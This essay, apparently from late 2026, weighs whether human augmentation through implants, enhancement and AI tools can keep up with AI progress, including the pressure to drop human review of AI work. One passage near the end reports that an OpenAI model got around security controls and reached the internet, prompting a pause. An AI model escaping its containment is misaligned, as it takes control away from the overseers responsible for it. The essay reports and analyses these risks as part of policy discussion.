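Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many AI tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score was 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). METR's "time horizon" is easier to interpret. It is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's was about three and a half hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*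 (June 2026) puts the time horizon's doubling time at roughly four months.

AI models are clearly improving, but the current rate is hard to measure. METR calls time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 cut its earlier figures for recent models by up to 20%. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), models now reach top scores within months on tests designed to stay hard for years. A model that fails half the time also can't replace someone whose mistakes have serious consequences.

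Implants have advanced much more slowly. Neuralink operated on three people in 2024 and had 21 participants by January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that it had more than 30 by November, and that the US Food and Drug Administration allowed it to start its first pivotal trial. A pivotal trial is a late-stage test of whether a device is safe and effective enough to sell. This one is for people with ALS, and the company hasn't said how long it will take. China is somewhat ahead on approval, as its regulator cleared an implant from Neuracle for clinical use in March 2026, according to Chu's *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*.

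Counting patients measures access to implants and not how much they improve thinking, but access matters if augmentation is to arrive first. Suppose the trial and the regulator's review take three years, and METR's horizon keeps doubling every four months. That is nine doublings:

16 hours × 2^9 ≈ 8,200 hours, or about four working years

The trend is not a reliable guide that far ahead. Still, a company can't freely redesign a device during a trial, while the AI it connects to may have changed several times before the first healthy customer can buy one. The best implants so far only match the speed of someone using a computer mouse or typing slowly.

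Ordinary software doesn't need surgery, so a person can use a better AI model on the day it comes out. This is the only kind of augmentation that keeps pace with AI, because most of the improvement is in the AI. It supports the claim that augmentation comes first only in the weak sense that a person using an AI can always accept its answer.

### How much AI research does AI do?

AI could pull further ahead if it takes over the work of improving itself. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure needs an outside check.

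Even taken at face value, 26% is too little to double the pace of research. If that work had once filled 26% of researchers' time and now took no time at all, the formula used earlier for faster brain links would give

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

Research would go 1.35 times as fast. It would go twice as fast if Claude did half the work. The calculation leaves out any help Claude gives with the other 74%, and it treats a share of work as a share of time, which may be wrong.

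Epoch's index shows no sustained doubling either. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, while a doubling would mean 28. The index's growth did speed up by about 90% in 2024, but well before Claude led a noticeable share of Anthropic's research. A recent acceleration might not be visible yet, since most of the increase in that share to 26% came after February and the resulting models may still be in development. Ramez Naam also reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026).

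AI does best at research when software can score each attempt. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic said in October 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had designed better quantum circuits for eight tasks. The model proposed a design, an automated evaluator scored it, and the model tried again without human input between rounds. Some of the circuits beat published ones by a factor of ten or more. Open-ended questions are harder for AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

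People therefore still matter for choosing problems and judging answers, although OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three futures that Anthropic considers. Progress might stall, which the company thinks is unlikely. AI might take over all the work of building its successors. The third possibility is that people keep directing AI, with 100 employees doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

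In the future where people keep directing AI, they would have little time to oversee its work, though the arrangement sounds like large-scale augmentation. If 100 people direct AI that does the work of 10,000, each has 36 seconds for every hour of work that a person would otherwise have done. If the AI does the work of 100,000, each has 3.6 seconds. They could set goals and look at a small sample of the results, but they couldn't follow the reasoning behind most of them.

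### What if AGI is decades away?

Many experts expect AGI much later than the AI companies do. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding prediction records. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey's definition of AGI is demanding, since the machine must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

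Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy (September 2026). If he is right, current trends could continue for years without producing AGI. But he objects to one method, and a better one might arrive soon.

If AGI arrived around 2050, implants would have more than two decades to improve. Biological enhancement would benefit less from that time because enhanced children have to grow up first. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, says they would become researchers at 20 to 25. If the first were born in 2030, they would start work between 2050 and 2055, around when the median expert expects AGI. The commenter accepts that starting ten years sooner could matter if AGI is 40 or 50 years away.

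Even if AGI arrives late, augmentation may not have achieved much by then. If AI progress is slow because the remaining problems are hard, the AI tools people use will improve slowly too. Implants and genetic methods could still advance separately, so a long delay helps them most. The case for implants is weaker, because extra years won't help if people can't make decisions much faster than they already express them.

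### When the person is the slow step

Even if augmented people got there first, competition might later push them out. Suppose an agent takes 40 minutes to do a job and a person takes 20 minutes to check it. As the agent gets faster, the advantage of skipping the check grows:

| Agent's time | Total with a check | Total without | Gain from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 60 minutes | 40 minutes | 1.5 times as fast |
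| 4 minutes | 24 minutes | 4 minutes | 6 times as fast |
| 24 seconds | 20.4 minutes | 24 seconds | 51 times as fast |

A company that stops requiring a person to approve every step can undercut one that keeps the requirement, so the second company has to follow or lose customers. Vinge similarly argued that if rules of conduct built into a superhuman machine were strict enough to be safe, they would make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and competition would favour the more dangerous version.

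The pressure is already visible inside Anthropic, where human code review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The software company described earlier responded to the same problem by letting almost a third of its code changes through without human review. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that Anthropic's September 2025 study also found more people trusting Claude with complete tasks, though that data is old and covers only one company's customers.

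But speed isn't all that matters to a company. Suppose each check costs $30 and catches 80% of errors, and 1% of jobs contain an error. The check pays for itself if

0.01 × 0.8 × cost of an error > $30

which means an error costing more than $3,750. If a better agent makes errors in only 0.1% of jobs, the threshold rises to $37,500. People therefore keep their place longest where a single mistake can do enormous damage, and lose it first in routine work.

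The company also has to pay for the harm itself. If it bears only a tenth of the harm and customers bear the rest, it will skip the check unless the total harm exceeds $37,500, even at the 1% error rate. Strict liability would return the threshold to $3,750. So courts and legislators can keep people involved without banning anything, but only until machines become better at checking than people.

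Laws can also directly require a person to be involved, as the EU's AI Act will for systems it classes as high-risk. Such a rule can guarantee that someone is present but not that they contribute, because an overloaded employee who approves everything meets the same formal requirement as a careful one. A strict rule in one country also gives companies a reason to move the work to another.

People may want human judgment for its own sake. Crowds still watch human chess players, although engines would beat all of them. When a town decides whether to close a school, the residents want a say as well as an accurate forecast of the consequences. This demand will probably outlast any human advantage in accuracy. But it mostly keeps people in charge of goals, which is the only role they had in Ashby's scheme for an automatic problem-solver.

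### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that companies may use what he calls human-like AI to replace people even when augmenting them would be better for society. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if its answers are indistinguishable from a person's. Many researchers and businesses have since treated imitating people as the goal.

Brynjolfsson, an economist, accepts that such machines could bring much higher productivity and more leisure. But a machine that does the same work as a person gives the employer an alternative to that person, who then loses bargaining power. As this happens to more people, they also lose political influence and come to depend on whoever owns the machines. The trap is that they may then be unable to change the arrangement. When a machine needs a skilled person to work with it, workers can still insist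 on a share of what it earns. Brynjolfsson also thinks augmentation creates far more value, because it produces new abilities and products instead of making the old products with fewer people.

He concludes that technologists, executives and policymakers currently have excessive incentives to automate. Taxes can create such an incentive. Suppose a worker costs $100 a day plus $15 in payroll tax, and a machine does the same work for $110 with no such tax. The machine uses $10 more of resources, but the employer saves $5 by buying it. Removing the tax difference would keep the worker employed without making anyone less productive.

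This is a good answer to the claim that efficiency alone drives people out of the process, since some of the pressure comes from rules that governments could change. It works less well as AI improves. If the machine cost $20 instead of $110, no ordinary tax reform would save the job, and keeping the worker would mean giving up $80 of output a day. Brynjolfsson's claim that augmentation creates more value also assumes that people will still have something to add. At that point, he could still defend augmentation as a way to preserve people's power, but he would have to accept the lost output.

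### Stop the machines and improve the people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want augmentation because they think AGI would be fatal. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence (an AI much better than people at essentially all mental tasks) built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the book's website, describes what they would do instead.

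They think alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its designers intend, is solvable but beyond today's researchers. Alchemists believed they were close to making gold and had no reliable way to tell they were wrong. AI researchers might be fooled in the same way, and with superintelligence they couldn't learn from a fatal mistake. Asking an AI to solve alignment wouldn't help, because any AI clever enough to do so would already be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer.

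People "one or two steps" beyond Einstein might do better. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, and people like him might learn to recognise when they are deceiving themselves. They would also have ordinary human emotions and motives, which Yudkowsky and Soares call "pre-aligned". The site's *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* adds that such people could design better treaties and institutions. It also expresses the hope, as tsvibt does, that faster medical progress would weaken the motive to build AGI.

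This plan's proponents say it needs a halt in AI development. They want enhanced researchers to have years or decades to work on alignment, and they call the plan very uncertain. Changing adults' brains would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but nobody has shown that it can raise intelligence.

tsvibt also supports enhancement with a "reversal test". Would making people less intelligent reduce the risk of human extinction? If not, and if today's level is unlikely to be exactly the best one, then raising it should reduce the risk. The weak step is the first answer. Someone who thinks AGI is the main danger could reply that less intelligent people would take longer to build it, or never manage to. More intelligence helps if it improves safety research faster than it improves AI, and the reversal test doesn't show that it would.

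Critics also reject the book's starting point. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls its argument a chain of thought experiments and unexamined premises, without the extraordinary evidence it needs. If Reason is right, the case for a halt fails, but people might still want enhancement to cure diseases or do better science.

A simpler way to favour augmentation over AGI is to build AI only as a tool. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* proposes closing off uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence while developing many other kinds of AI. The tools already exist, so this approach doesn't depend on a breakthrough in biology. But it still requires a way to stop companies from turning a good tool into an autonomous agent, which they can do simply by removing the need for the user's approval.

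### Merge with the machines

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, shares Musk's wish to join people to AI. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he argued that if people and superhuman machines both want to be the dominant species, they will come into conflict. He thought a merge was probably the best outcome, since it would put everyone on the same team. He also thought it had begun, because phones already directed what people did and search engines shaped what they believed. He counted both electrodes in the brain and a close friendship with a chatbot as forms of merging.

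He has since co-founded Merge Labs, which has raised $252 million from OpenAI and others. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, the company hopes to read the brain with ultrasound, which reaches centimetres into tissue, while electrodes reach millimetres. Specially designed proteins would attach to neurons and make their activity easier to detect. Delivering the proteins would presumably take gene therapy, and no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. Merge Labs will start with patients, and co-founder Alex Blania expects the work to take "many years". He considers such a device as important as AGI itself, because it would let people use AI to imagine and understand more.

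Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* presents merging with AI as an alternative to restricting it. It argues that strict limits would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion, and that people will probably accept the risks of AI instead. They would then need new technology to keep any control over the world.

Merging doesn't require a pause, but it probably needs one to achieve its purpose. If AGI arrives within a few years, the devices will come too late. If the devices arrive in time, the AI half will keep improving while the brain stays much the same. The person then becomes the slow step in the merged system, and a competitor can run the AI half without them. In 2025 Altman said he would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond, and that he might want a device that only reads brain activity (Buntz, 2025, *Altman’s rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT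 dreams*). Such a device would be a very convenient way to give the AI input, but it wouldn't make the person any more necessary.

The proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Time it needs | Does it need AI to slow down? |
|---|---|---|
| Enhance researchers (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Years or decades | Yes, AI development must stop first |
| Build only AI tools (Keep The Future Human) | Little, since tools exist | Yes, it rules out AGI |
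| Merge through implants (Musk, Merge Labs) | Many years | Probably, if people are to stay equal partners |
| Merge through phones and chatbots (Altman) | Already under way | No, but it doesn't keep people level with AI |

### Are augmented people safer?

Vinge doubted that amplifying human intelligence was safer, partly because one of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". He added that people evolved to treat competition as deadly, and still do in a modern world where losers can copy the winners or join them. He thought a mind built from scratch might be gentler than one that grew out of "fang and talon".

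This contradicts Yudkowsky and Soares's description of people as pre-aligned. Their partial answer is to choose visibly kind people, enhance them slowly and put them in a well-designed institution. They accept that fears of a power grab are reasonable. People are much better at judging each other's motives than an AI's, but they have also trusted many charming tyrants. The institution would also have to restrain people cleverer than its designers.

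Cost could also create an elite, even if nobody intended it. Core Memory estimates that enough gene therapy for one adult brain would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or far more. Prices might fall, but the first buyers would have an advantage until then. A chatbot is much cheaper, so augmentation with ordinary software benefits more people, though whoever runs the model still controls it.

Vinge hoped that a machine built from scratch might be gentler than an augmented human. That hope is weaker now because today's AI models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and may pick up some human aggression without the emotions that restrain it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a model that sounds human has very different motives. If they are right, we can learn little about current AI from Vinge's comparison, but his worry about powerful people still applies.

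Vinge had a more unusual doubt about merging. He asked what fellow-feeling a mind that grows for long enough can have with the person it used to be. Altman wanted one team whose members all care about each other, but Vinge's question suggests that joining might change the human members so much that they would no longer care about people who hadn't joined.

### What the pauses of 2026 amount to

In August 2026 the AI companies seemed to be slowing down without a formal agreement to do so (Siegler, 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*). On 12 September the four biggest companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet. The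 company says it lost ground to competitors because of the pause.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone the first stage of training its next model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Smaller experiments are continuing, and the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help improve later ones. That rule doesn't appear to stop it from using older models in the meantime.

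A six-week delay is about a third of the time it takes METR's time horizon to double. The delay gives engineers time to fix security flaws, and Anthropic says it has dealt with more than 18,000 of them. Raising an enhanced researcher would take more than 170 times as long as the delay, and even the trial of Neuralink's implant will almost certainly continue after the delay ends.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far superintelligent systems can exceed human abilities, and raising the limit in steps once developers have shown that each step is safe. According to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that took away people's control of their future. The proposed limit would matter more for augmentation because it could give people time to catch up. If regulators measured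 it against what people can do with their tools, better augmentation would also raise it. But nobody has explained how to measure the gap between human and AI abilities, and a system that can do years of work unattended may be hard to follow even if it is no smarter than its users.

All of these measures are voluntary. Amodei says that only legislation can make every company comply, and has proposed principles for a US law that include compulsory testing and independent assessors inside the companies. OpenAI wants common standards so that careful companies don't lose to faster ones. Both acknowledge the competitive pressure that also pushes people out of the process. A US law would ease that pressure among American companies, but Yudkowsky and Soares's plan would need every country able to build superintelligence to stop for as long as the enhanced researchers needed.
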